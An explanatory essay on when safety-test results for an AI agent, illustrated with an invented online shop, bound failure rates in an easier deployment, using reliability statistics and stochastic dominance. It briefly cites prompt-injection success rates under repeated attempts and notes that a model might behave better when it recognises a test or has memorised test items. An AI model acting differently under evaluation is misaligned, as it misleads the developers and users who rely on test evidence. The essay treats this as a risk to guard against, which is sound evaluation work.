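# Can safety evidence transfer when an AI is deployed somewhere easier?

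## What does it mean to carry safety evidence to an easier setting?

Safety evidence for an AI system is mostly a record of how it behaved in tests. Developers tend to test the system under harsher conditions than ordinary use, with requests chosen to cause trouble, and then release it to people who mostly want ordinary things. Carrying the evidence over to this easier setting means assuming that the system will fail no more often there than it did in the tests.

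Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop wants an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) to answer customers' messages and to look up or change their orders. In a routine request, a customer asks where a parcel is. An awkward request is muddled, such as one involving two orders under one name with a refund due on half of each. A hostile request comes from someone trying to get into another customer's account. The developer counts a failure only when the agent shows or changes an order that does not belong to the person asking. In 5,000 test requests, 70% of them hostile, 20% awkward and 10% routine, the agent never fails. In the live shop, 90% of requests are routine, 9% awkward and 1% hostile. The developer reasons that because the agent failed rarely in the test, it will fail no more often in the live shop.

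The premise of that sentence is that whatever looks routine to the shop is also easy for the agent, which readers can easily overlook.

### A failure rate belongs to a system in a setting

The *setting* is all the conditions in which a system works: its users, tasks, tools, surroundings and oversight. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act and can fail. In the shop, each request is a demand. The *failure rate* is the probability of a specified failure per demand, which reliability engineers call the probability of failure on demand. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of demand occurs in a setting. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described the operational profile as a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies, and advised testers to choose test cases in the same proportions.

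Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use nearly the same vocabulary for teams of language-model agents. They split the demands into K kinds, with shares p₁ to p_K that add up to one. If the system fails at rate q_k on demands of kind k, its overall failure rate is

$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, q_k .$$

So half of the formula describes the customers, whom the developer does not control. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much this matters with an image classifier that recognises cats 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86% for the same classifier, though neither has made a mistake. On the real German mix of roughly four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

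The same arithmetic applies to the shop. Here are two agents it might have bought, with made-up failure rates per 100,000 requests:

| | Share of test | Share of real use | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10% | 90% | 5 | 150 |
| Awkward | 20% | 9% | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile | 70% | 1% | 40 | 5 |
| Overall rate in the test | | | 30.5 | 20.5 |
| Overall rate in real use | | | 5.8 | 136 |

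Agent A behaves as the developer expects and fails about a fifth as often in the shop as in the test. Agent B checks identity when a message seems fraudulent and skips the check when it doesn't. It does better than Agent A on the test, but then fails more than six times as often once it is live. Agent A would have a clean run of 5,000 about 22% of the time and Agent B about 36%, so the developer cannot tell from a clean run which agent the shop has. Comparing the profiles doesn't identify the agent either, even though this test is harder in the strict sense that statisticians call stochastic dominance.

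### What a clean test run proves

An estimate is a best guess at the failure rate, while an upper bound is a figure that the true rate does not exceed, at a stated level of confidence. They differ most when a test shows no failures. The natural estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe, but the bound is a small positive number that depends on how long the test ran.

The derivation is short, and Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use it for the computers that shut down nuclear reactors. Suppose the true failure rate is q. One test passes with probability 1 − q, and N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − q)^N. The higher q is, the less likely the clean run becomes. Now find the q at which a clean run would have only some small probability α:

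$$(1-q)^N = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1-\alpha^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

Any higher failure rate would have made a clean run even less likely, so the tester rules out all higher rates with confidence 1 − α. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the number as 4,602. The shop's 5,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.092%.

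Engineers have used this reasoning when the stakes were high. The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The original requirement had been ten times stricter, but Bishop and colleagues recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported it.

The bound depends on its assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo list those in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Test cases must have the same distribution as demands in real use, the tests must be independent of one another, and the tester must have a reliable way of noticing a failure. The first assumption matters most here, and the shop's developer broke it on purpose. The 0.092% is a bound for a shop in which seven in ten messages come from would-be thieves. Only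 500 of the tests were routine, and taken alone they show only that the failure rate on routine requests is below about 0.9%. Without the premise about difficulty, the developer can make only this much weaker claim about routine requests.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. The basic method still draws every test input independently from the distribution of real use, but the paper extends it to tests from another distribution.

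Independent tests are harder to get from a language model than from a reactor trip system, which engineers can reset between tests. Tunctürk and colleagues ran three agents ten times each on nine chemical substances and kept 267 of the 270 results. They put the effective number of tests between 9 and 267, because ten runs on the same substance, such as acetone, are not ten different demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, varied the degree of doubt about independence in a nuclear example and concluded that assuming it can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

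Figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, provide a check on this. VentureBeat took them from the February 2026 model card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its test results. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had got through in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, that figure would have passed 98% by the twentieth attempt, so some targets must be far harder to breach than others. Yet *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial and extrapolates from stress tests to the failures expected in sustained operation, which adds an assumption of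 independence to the shop's inference.

### Five meanings of "easier"

People call a setting easier for at least five reasons, and the inference does not mean the same thing for all of them.

The shop's case is the simplest, because the new setting has a milder mix of the same demands. The rates q_k stay the same and only the shares p_k change, so simple arithmetic gives the new overall failure rate. The test has already covered every kind of demand the agent will meet.

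Weaker opponents also lower the failure rate, but only for failures that an opponent causes. Agent B would still make mistakes with honest customers if there were no thieves. In the Opus figures, the failure rate is 17.8% against an attacker who gives up after one attempt and 78.6% against a patient one. It is therefore important to define what counts as a demand, because the rate per attempt differs from the rate per attacker.

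With fewer tools or permissions, some failures become impossible. If the shop's agent can read orders but not edit them, no test is needed to show that it won't wrongly edit one. It is less certain whether restriction makes the remaining failures more or less likely. In the same VentureBeat report, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, which suggests that restriction can help. It may also cause failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) remark that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against what developers or users intended. An agent may encounter such a tool failure when it tries to use a tool that the new setting lacks. The researchers also warn against treating their own good forecasts as evidence of robustness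 when what a model is able to do changes abruptly.

Lower stakes leave the failure rate alone and reduce the harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep the two apart with a standard formula from risk analysis:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

The risk score weights a severe violation at 1 and a mild one at 0.25. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, its risk is 0.02 where every violation is severe and 0.005 where every violation is mild. A developer may reasonably release it in the second setting and not the first because its failures matter less there. But it would be wrong to report that failures have become rarer, since the agent breaks rules just as often in both settings.

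Whether closer supervision lowers the failure rate depends on what the developer counts as a failure. If only wrong actions that take effect count, an approver who stops half of the agent's wrong actions halves the failure rate. If attempts count too, the approver reduces the harm but not the failure rate. A developer who counts attempts in testing but only effects in deployment will make the deployment look safer than it would under a consistent count.

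Supervision can also change over the course of a deployment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in real use of its models, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so for now people do tend to supervise easier work more closely. But new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%, so they were still monitoring its work. Still, the oversight a deployment gets in its first month is a poor guide to what it will get a year later.

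### Why developers want the inference

Direct evidence about rare failures requires many tests. Under the bound, the number of clean tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, from 4,600 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 to 4.6 million for 1 in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million means a thousand failures daily, and an ordinary evaluation would most likely show none.

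Failure rates are harder to bound for long agent tasks, because testers can usually do fewer runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry a cyberattack through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It averages ten runs per model, each of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Those runs measure ability, not safety, but a safety test that used as many tokens would also have only ten runs, and ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI reported a much larger test in September 2026, when its checks on GPT-6 Astra included a simulation on more than 54,000 items of internal work with Codex, its coding agent. If all 54,000 had been independent and free of failures, they would have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 in 11,700, at 99% confidence. That is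 not very reassuring for failures that would be catastrophic even once. Williams and colleagues describe the same limit in their own method, which replays past conversations with a new model. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it even once is about one in ten.

Developers already have a great deal of evidence from hard cases. Williams and colleagues describe the industry's pre-release tests as consisting largely of prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. This is a sensible use of a limited budget if the aim is to find and fix failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues for concentrating tests of AI agents where serious failures seem most likely, as engineers already do when they simulate rare structural collapses. But the resulting failure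 count comes from a mix of inputs that no user will ever produce. The developer can discard the count as a measure of ordinary use, or can argue that ordinary use is easier and keep the count as an upper bound on failures there.

The argument has precedents in engineering. Musa and Ackerman described "testing compression", in which testers cut out repetitive cases so that failures appear faster than they would in the field. In their example the compression factor was two, so they halved the failure rate measured in test to predict the rate in operation. In other branches of engineering, designers build a part to survive more stress than it will ever meet, then trust it under normal stress. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, accepted that reasoning for such parts but doubted it for software. They argued that it requires a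 system that responds smoothly to changing conditions and a stress factor that somebody can identify and increase, and that software normally has neither. Software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. They were writing about conventional programs, but Agent B would fit their description, because the testers increased the hostility, which was not what made it fail.

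## When does a harder test bound the failure rate in an easier setting?

Agent A failed more often as requests got harder, while Agent B failed most on the routine ones. The failure rate from a hard test is an upper bound for an easier setting when the agent behaves like Agent A and the two mixes of requests meet a further condition. The argument comes from the theory of stochastic orders, in which statisticians compare whole distributions rather than just their averages. *Ordered Families of Distributions* (Lehmann, 1955) compares several ways of defining such an order. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) credits Lehmann with the usual one, first-order stochastic dominance.

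### Comparing two mixes of requests

Give the shop a new test and a new set of customers, with rounder numbers than before:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20% | 70% |
| Awkward | 30% | 20% |
| Hostile | 50% | 10% |
| Harder than routine | 80% | 30% |
| Harder than awkward | 50% | 10% |

The test dominates real use if, above every level of difficulty, it has at least as large a share of the requests. Write X_H for the difficulty of a random request from the harder setting and X_E for one from the easier setting. Dominance then means

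$$P(X_H > x) \ge P(X_E > x) \quad \text{for every } x .$$

Three levels of difficulty need only two comparisons, and the last two rows of the table make them.

The developer's forecast of the live mix can be quite wrong without invalidating the comparison, because this test dominates every mix in which at most 80% of requests are harder than routine and at most 50% are hostile. Like IEC 61508, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires that the test inputs represent the deployment. Dominance is a weaker requirement on the inputs, since the test may misrepresent deployment as long as it errs towards harder inputs, but the developer has to assume something about how the system fails.

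### The theorem and its proof

That assumption is *monotone failure*: the system's failure rate q(x) never falls as the difficulty x rises. If the harder setting dominates the easier one and failure is monotone, then

$$E[q(X_E)] \le E[q(X_H)],$$

so the system fails no more often, on average, in the easier setting.

To prove it, take 1,000 live requests and 1,000 test requests in the proportions above. Line up each thousand from easiest to hardest and match them by rank, the easiest live request with the easiest test request and so on upwards:

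| Rank | Live request | Test request |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | routine | routine |
| 201–500 | routine | awkward |
| 501–700 | routine | hostile |
| 701–900 | awkward | hostile |
| 901–1,000 | hostile | hostile |

Dominance guarantees that the live request in each pair is never harder than its test partner. Suppose the live request at some rank were harder. Then that request and every live request ranked above it would exceed the partner's difficulty, but in the test only requests ranked above the partner could exceed it. The share of requests above the partner's difficulty would therefore be larger in real use than in the test, which dominance rules out.

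Because failure is monotone, the live request in each pair is no more likely to fail than its partner. Each setting's average failure rate is the sum of its failure probabilities divided by 1,000, so the live setting's average cannot be higher than the test's.

The same proof works for any number of levels if ranks become fractions u between 0 and 1. Let F(x) be the share of requests with difficulty x or less, and let F⁻¹(u) be the lowest difficulty at which that share reaches u. Dominance means that F_H(x) ≤ F_E(x) everywhere, so the easier setting reaches each share u at the same difficulty or a lower one, and

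$$E[q(X_E)] = \int_0^1 q\big(F_E^{-1}(u)\big)\,du \;\le\; \int_0^1 q\big(F_H^{-1}(u)\big)\,du = E[q(X_H)] .$$

An agent that fails on 0.1% of routine requests, 1% of awkward ones and 5% of hostile ones has a failure rate of 2.82% in the test and 0.77% in real use.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the test's true failure rate from counts. With 28 failures in 1,000 test requests, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound on that rate of about 3.8% at 95% confidence. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) use the same method for simulated robots in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. If the theorem's premises hold, the 3.8% bound also applies to real use at the same confidence level, because the failure rate there is no higher than the true rate in the test.

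### How the bound fails

Another agent might be careless with friendly messages and fail on 6% of routine requests, 1% of awkward ones and 2% of hostile ones. The two mixes are the same as before, so the test still dominates, but this agent's failure rate is 2.5% in the test and 4.6% in real use. In the table of pairs, 500 routine live requests are matched with awkward or hostile test requests, and in each of those pairs the agent is now more likely to fail on the routine request.

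Rank is not the only basis for the matching, and a different one shows more precisely what the developer is assuming. Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, showed that the pairs can include as many identical partners as the two distributions allow without breaking the order. Here 200 routine, 200 awkward and 100 hostile live requests can each have a partner of the same kind, and those 500 pairs cancel out. That leaves 500 routine live requests opposite 100 awkward and 400 hostile test requests. For these two mixes, then, the bound holds exactly when

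$$q_{\text{routine}} \le 0.2\, q_{\text{awkward}} + 0.8\, q_{\text{hostile}} .$$

Monotone failure guarantees this, but the bound doesn't require it. An agent with failure rates of 1%, 0.5% and 2% isn't monotone but still satisfies the condition, because the right-hand side is 1.7%. The careless agent doesn't satisfy it, because its 6% rate is far above its right-hand side of 1.8%. So the premise, though it sounds like a general one about difficulty, is a claim about routine requests, which are the least common kind in this test.

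Dominance matters as much as monotone failure does. To see why, write the average failure rate as a sum of steps up the scale of difficulty:

$$q = q_{\text{routine}} + (q_{\text{awkward}} - q_{\text{routine}})\,P(\text{harder than routine}) + (q_{\text{hostile}} - q_{\text{awkward}})\,P(\text{hostile}).$$

For the first agent this gives 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.8 + 4% × 0.5 = 2.82% in the test, as before. Lecture notes from Durham University, *Stochastic Processes (2021/22)* (2021), prove the theorem with a continuous version of this formula. When failure is monotone, every step is zero or positive, and dominance makes each share at least as large in the test as in the easier setting.

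The formula also shows that without dominance, some monotone pattern of failure always breaks the bound. If dominance fails at some level, real use has a larger share of requests above that level than the test does. A system that never fails at or below that level and fails 1% of the time above it has a monotone failure pattern, yet it fails more often in real use than in the test. More generally, Mosler and Scarsini note that every increasing function is a limit of sums of such threshold patterns, so a comparison that holds at every threshold holds for every increasing function.

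An agent can fail more often in real use than in a test that is harder on average. Suppose the test is 40% routine, 10% awkward and 50% hostile requests, and real use is 30% routine, 60% awkward and 10% hostile. If the three levels count as 1, 2 and 3 for difficulty, the test averages 2.1 and real use averages 1.8. But 70% of requests in real use are awkward or hostile, compared with 60% in the test. An agent that handles routine requests perfectly and fails on 1% of the others therefore has a failure rate of 0.6% in the test and 0.7% in real use.

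A small breach of dominance does limited damage, though. If the live share never exceeds the test share by more than α at any level, a monotone system's failure rate can rise by at most α times the gap between its highest and lowest rates. In this example α is 0.1 and the gap is one percentage point, so the rise can be at most 0.1 points, which was the actual rise. Vincent and colleagues make a similar allowance for robots, but they compare runs by cost rather than difficulty. They measure a harmful mismatch by how far the simulator's share of runs at or below some cost exceeds the real share. A mismatch of zero means dominance, with the simulator as the harder setting. For plain success or failure, their correction adds α to the upper bound. They tested it on a simulated walking robot by varying the randomness of its starting position, and the corrected bound held at the stated confidence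 level whenever the true failure rate stayed within the tolerance. They acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult.

A developer who is willing to assume more about the system doesn't need full dominance. One of the weaker orders that Mosler and Scarsini describe takes the share of requests at or above each level and compares running totals of those shares, starting from the hardest level. This order is enough when the failure rate rises faster and faster with difficulty. The test above would then pass, because 50% of its requests are at the top level, against 10% in real use, and adding the shares above routine gives 110 for the test (50 + 60) and 80 for real use (10 + 70). But whether the failure rate rises "faster and faster" depends on the numbers assigned to the levels, and nobody has shown that the step from routine to awkward equals the step from awkward to hostile.

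### What the premises require

Difficulty has to mean difficulty for this system. A developer could define it as the system's own chance of failing on a request, which would make failure monotone by definition. But checking dominance would then require knowing the failure rates on live requests, which is what the developer is trying to find out. A visible measure, such as how hostile a message is or how long a person would need to answer it, lets anyone check dominance, but monotone failure is then an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish and that may be false.

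The agent must also fail equally often on requests of the same difficulty in both settings. Lindvall notes that the matching argument still works when different requests tie in difficulty, as many do under a label as broad as "routine". The tied requests then need the same average failure rate in the test as in real use. They may well not have it, because testers write tidier requests than customers do. Suppose that the agent with test failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% fails on 3%, 4% and 6% of live requests at the same difficulty levels. Failure still rises with difficulty in both settings, and the test still dominates, but the live failure rate is 3.5%, compared with 2.82% in the test.

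Strictly, the live failure rate only needs to be no higher than the test rate at each level. A model could violate even this weaker condition at every level at once if it behaves better when it recognises a test, or if it has learned the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore also requires that robustness extend beyond the particular test items, so that a pass is evidence of safety rather than of having learned the test.

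*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds the chance that an AI agent gets through a series of milestones in a limited number of attempts, given a cap on its chance of success at each attempt. The cap must hold after every possible history, so equal averages are not enough when one demand leads to another. In the paper's counterexample, with probability r, a hidden factor settled at the start of a campaign makes every attempt succeed; otherwise every attempt fails. Each attempt on its own succeeds with probability r, but two attempts also both succeed with probability r, instead of the r² they would have if they were independent. If r is 10%, both succeed in one campaign in ten instead of one in a hundred. A shop would run the same risk if it tested its agent on single messages and then let thieves hold long conversations with it.

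The proof allows deployment to include kinds of demand that the test lacked, provided they can be placed on the scale. For example, a test consisting only of hostile requests dominates every mix of the three kinds, so a developer who was certain of monotone failure could rely on it to release the agent to routine customers. The bound can fail when nobody can place a new kind of demand on the scale. Suppose customers start sending photographs of receipts, which make up one live request in twenty, and the agent fails on half of them. The live failure rate then rises from 0.77% to 3.2%, and the test's 2.82% is no longer a bound. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes the same point about CARLA, a driving simulator. A high success rate in the simulator supports a claim about safe urban driving only with a further argument about which situations the simulator covers and how often cars meet them on the road.

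*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) looks for the smallest change of setting that would push a system's average loss past a chosen limit. It measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is infinite if the new setting contains anything the old one could not produce, even one demand in a million, so the method covers only new mixes of old demands. Among those mixes, the smallest change that pushes the loss past the limit gives extra weight to the demands that already cause the most loss. For the careless agent, these are routine requests, and a milder clientele would send many more of them.

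Finally, the deployed system and its safeguards must be the ones the developer tested. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, treats retraining a machine-learning component or moving to another country as a change in the failure rate. It treats the old and new rates as two unknowns that may be related. The analysis also separates failures that a safety subsystem would catch from those it would miss, because a change can affect both. For the shop, even swapping the identity-check software would require a new argument.

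A long record with the old system can even make the estimate for the new one worse. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more data engineers have on a previous system, the more slowly their estimate moves to the correct rate for the new one. Suppose an agent handled 10,000 requests without a failure, and an update then raised its failure rate to 1%. After 1,000 more requests and ten failures, an engineer who pooled all the data would estimate 0.09%. With an old record of only 1,000 requests, the estimate would be 0.5%, which is still too low but closer. The paper recommends modelling the expected effect of the change instead, which takes expert judgement, and warns that uncertainty about that effect will often outweigh the information from the old data.

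### More than one kind of difficulty

So far each request has had a single level of difficulty. Suppose instead that a request can be hostile, muddled, both or neither:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 70% |
| Hostile only | 50% | 0% |
| Muddled only | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 30% |

Suppose half of test requests are hostile and half are muddled, compared with 30% for each in real use. The test is then harder in each dimension. But suppose also that no test request is both hostile and muddled, while in real use every hostile request is also muddled. An agent that fails on 2% of requests that are both, and on nothing else, will pass this test however long it runs, then fail on 0.6% of live requests. This happens even though the agent's failure is monotone, meaning that adding either kind of difficulty never makes it safer. A developer who kept separate sets of test prompts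 for hostility and muddle would create such a test.

Mosler and Scarsini show that dominance in each dimension does not always imply overall dominance. It does if the dimensions are independent in both settings, or more generally if they depend on each other in the same way in both. With independent dimensions and the same shares, 25% of test requests would be both hostile and muddled, compared with 9% of live ones, and the theorem would apply again. *AI Sandboxes* likewise grades test environments on several dimensions and cautions that strong grades on each do not prove that the evidence is sufficient for a claim that depends on the dimensions jointly.

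The full condition is stricter. Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, considered scales on which some pairs can't be ranked, such as a hostile request and a muddled one. They define dominance as every bounded increasing function having at least as high an average in the harder setting. Volker Strassen showed that this is equivalent to being able to match each demand in the easier setting with one at least as high in the harder setting. In the shop, the developer would have to compare the shares of requests that are hostile, muddled, either and both, and comparing the share that are both would have exposed the problem. The number of comparisons grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

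Often neither setting dominates. If the test has more hostile requests but real use has more long conversations, an agent that fails only in long conversations will do worse in real use. A single difficulty score can hide this, because the score depends on how somebody chose to weight hostility against length. Mosler and Scarsini mention an order for when the weights are unknown. It requires the harder setting to have at least as large a share of cases above every threshold, for every choice of weights. A test with fewer long conversations than real use fails this requirement when length gets nearly all the weight. The developer can still use the theorem for failures that depend on hostility alone, but needs separate evidence about long conversations.

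### Volume and severity

When every premise holds, the developer has a bound on failures per request, but not on the total number of failures, because real use usually involves many more requests than a test. An agent that fails on 2.82% of test requests and 0.77% of live ones has about 28 expected failures in a 1,000-request test and 77 in 10,000 live requests. Expected failures exceed the test's once the shop handles more than about 3.7 times as many requests as the test contained. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the developer needs to know the chance of having none, which is (1 − q)^N for N independent requests with failure rate q. At a rate of 0.77%, that chance is 46% over 100 requests and about 1 in 2,300 over 1,000.

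A bound also applies only to the kind of failure that the testers counted. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the broader definitions of failure included gibberish or answers that should have been refusals, and the ratios between models' failure rates varied with the definition. An agent's failures may be monotone under one definition but not another, so the developer has to argue for monotonicity separately under each.

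A bound on the failure rate also doesn't limit the harm. Suppose that the shop's fraud team reverses most thefts within the hour, so a failure on a hostile request costs $5 on average, while a failure on an awkward request costs $20. A failure on a routine request costs $500, because it sends an expensive parcel to a stranger and nobody checks up on honest customers. If the agent fails on 0.1% of routine requests, 1% of awkward ones and 5% of hostile ones, the average loss per request is about 29 cents in the test's mix and 42 cents in the live mix, even though the agent fails less than a third as often in the live mix. The theorem can bound the loss too, but only if the expected loss per request, which is the failure rate times the cost of a failure, never falls as requests get harder. Here it is 50 cents for a routine request and 25 cents for a hostile one.

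## What can be claimed when nobody is sure that easier means safer?

A developer who can't justify assuming monotone failure can't use the theorem, but the test results are still some evidence. Bishop and Povyakalo assume nothing about which requests are hard, so their bound is weaker. Another group of reliability researchers, centred on City, University of London, asks an assessor for the probability that the new setting is no worse, and combines it with the test record.

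### Counting only the tests that resemble real use

Suppose the agent passes all 1,000 requests in the second shop test, of which 200 are routine, 300 awkward and 500 hostile. If real use had the same mix, the 95% bound on the failure rate would be ln(20)/1,000, or 0.30%. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what bound can still be claimed when the mixes differ.

Let n_i be the number of tests of kind i, p_i that kind's share of real use and q_i its unknown failure rate. The chance of a clean run is then

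$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i} \;\le\; e^{-\sum_i n_i q_i}.$$

As before, the tester rules out any set of failure rates that would have made the clean run less likely than α. Every set that remains satisfies

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha).$$

The left-hand side is the number of failures one would have expected in the test. At 95% confidence the limit is about three, so the question becomes how high the live failure rate could be if the agent was "due" three failures in the test and got lucky. That depends on which requests would have caused them:

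| | Clean tests | Share of real use | Profile ratio | Live failure rate if this kind was due all three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.05% |
| Awkward | 300 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.20% |
| Hostile | 500 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.06% |

Routine requests give the worst case. Spreading the three failures over several kinds can't make it any worse, because a failure moved from the routine row to another row adds less to the live rate. In general,

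$$q_{\text{live}} \;\le\; \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha) \;=\; \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i/N}\right)\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N},$$

where N is the total number of tests. The bracket on the right is the *profile ratio*, a kind's share of real use divided by its share of the test. The bound for a matching mix is multiplied by the largest such ratio.

Bishop and Povyakalo treat each kind as a bin with limited capacity, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. They fill the worst bin first, and any excess spills into the next. One bin is enough if the worst kind had at least three tests (for 95% confidence) or five (for 99%).

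With a ratio of 3.5, the 1,000 tests count as about 286, because the hard test undersampled requests that are common in the easier setting. This is the size of the largest subset of the tests that matches the live proportions: all 200 routine requests, 57 awkward ones and 29 hostile ones. The other 714 tests, nearly all from the harder end, don't improve the bound.

In this example, assuming monotone failure lowers the bound from 1.05% to 0.30%. If the agent can't fail more often on routine requests than on harder ones, the worst case consistent with a failure-free test is the same failure rate on every kind of request, which gives 0.30%. In the shop's original test of 5,000 requests, the ratio for routine requests was 9, so without the assumption the 99% bound rises from 0.092% to 0.83%. Agent B's live failure rate was 0.136%, above the first bound and well below the second.

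The method doesn't take into account how easy a setting is. The shares in the test and in real use each add up to one, so unless they are identical, at least one kind has a larger share in real use than in the test, and the largest ratio of real-use share to test share is above 1. Any change in the mix therefore weakens the safety claim a developer can make using this method alone.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the requests. It assumes that live requests of each kind fail as often as test requests of that kind, which is easier to believe when the kinds are narrow. But suppose that gift orders are 7% of live requests and that only five of the 200 routine tests involved one. Treating gift orders as a separate kind, instead of assuming they are like other routine requests, raises the largest ratio from 3.5 to 14 and the bound from 1.05% to about 4.2%.

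### Extra tests where the mix might shift

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand. This gives a 95% bound of 0.1% on the probability of failure, if the mix of tests matches the mix of demands in use. One class had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in use, its share is 51 times larger than in testing, and the bound grows by the same factor, to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives about 4.0%, which is 40 times the original bound.

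The tester can protect against a class's share being larger than expected by Δp by adding N × Δp tests of that class, here only 300. The bound then stays at 0.1% even if the rare class grows by ten percentage points. A ten-point rise in one of the other classes, which had 234 tests, could still raise the bound about 2.3-fold. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes would prevent that too, but would make the whole test 50% longer.

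By the same rule, the shop's developer could recover the 0.30% bound with 500 more routine tests, if the agent passes them. Running these tests is often a better use of time than arguing about monotone failure, since routine requests are easy to write and the developer is worried about failures on exactly these requests.

If a test includes no requests of a certain kind, the agent could pass it without a failure and still fail on every request of that kind in real use. The bound on the failure rate therefore has to include that kind's whole share of real use. If photographs of receipts make up 5% of live requests and the test had none, the bound is 6.0%, with five percentage points for the photographs and one for everything else. Sixteen clean tests with photographs would bring it back to 1.0%, but someone has to think of testing photographs first.

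A developer who knows very little about the future mix needs many more tests. When the mix is known, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. If any one of the three kinds might make up all of real use, it takes about 3,000 tests of each kind, or 9,000 in total.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Developers usually have some reason to think that a setting is easier. The profile ratio doesn't use this information, but Bayesian statistics can. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. But when a test shows no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution for an unknown failure rate.

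Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended this to an old system with a track record and a new one that is supposed to be better. They added the *no-worse belief*, the assessor's probability that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one. They point out that the same mathematics covers one system in two environments.

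On its own, the belief that the new system is no worse than the old one supports only a weak safety claim. Suppose the old failure rate is known to be 0.1% and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system's rate is no higher. The new system's expected failure rate could still be 10.1%, because nothing the assessor has said about the other 10% rules out a system that always fails. A few tests of the new system greatly reduce the worst-case expected rate. If the assessor is only 99% confident that the old rate was at most 0.1%, ten tests without a failure bring it down from 11% to 0.5%. But no number of tests brings it below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system might be better than that.

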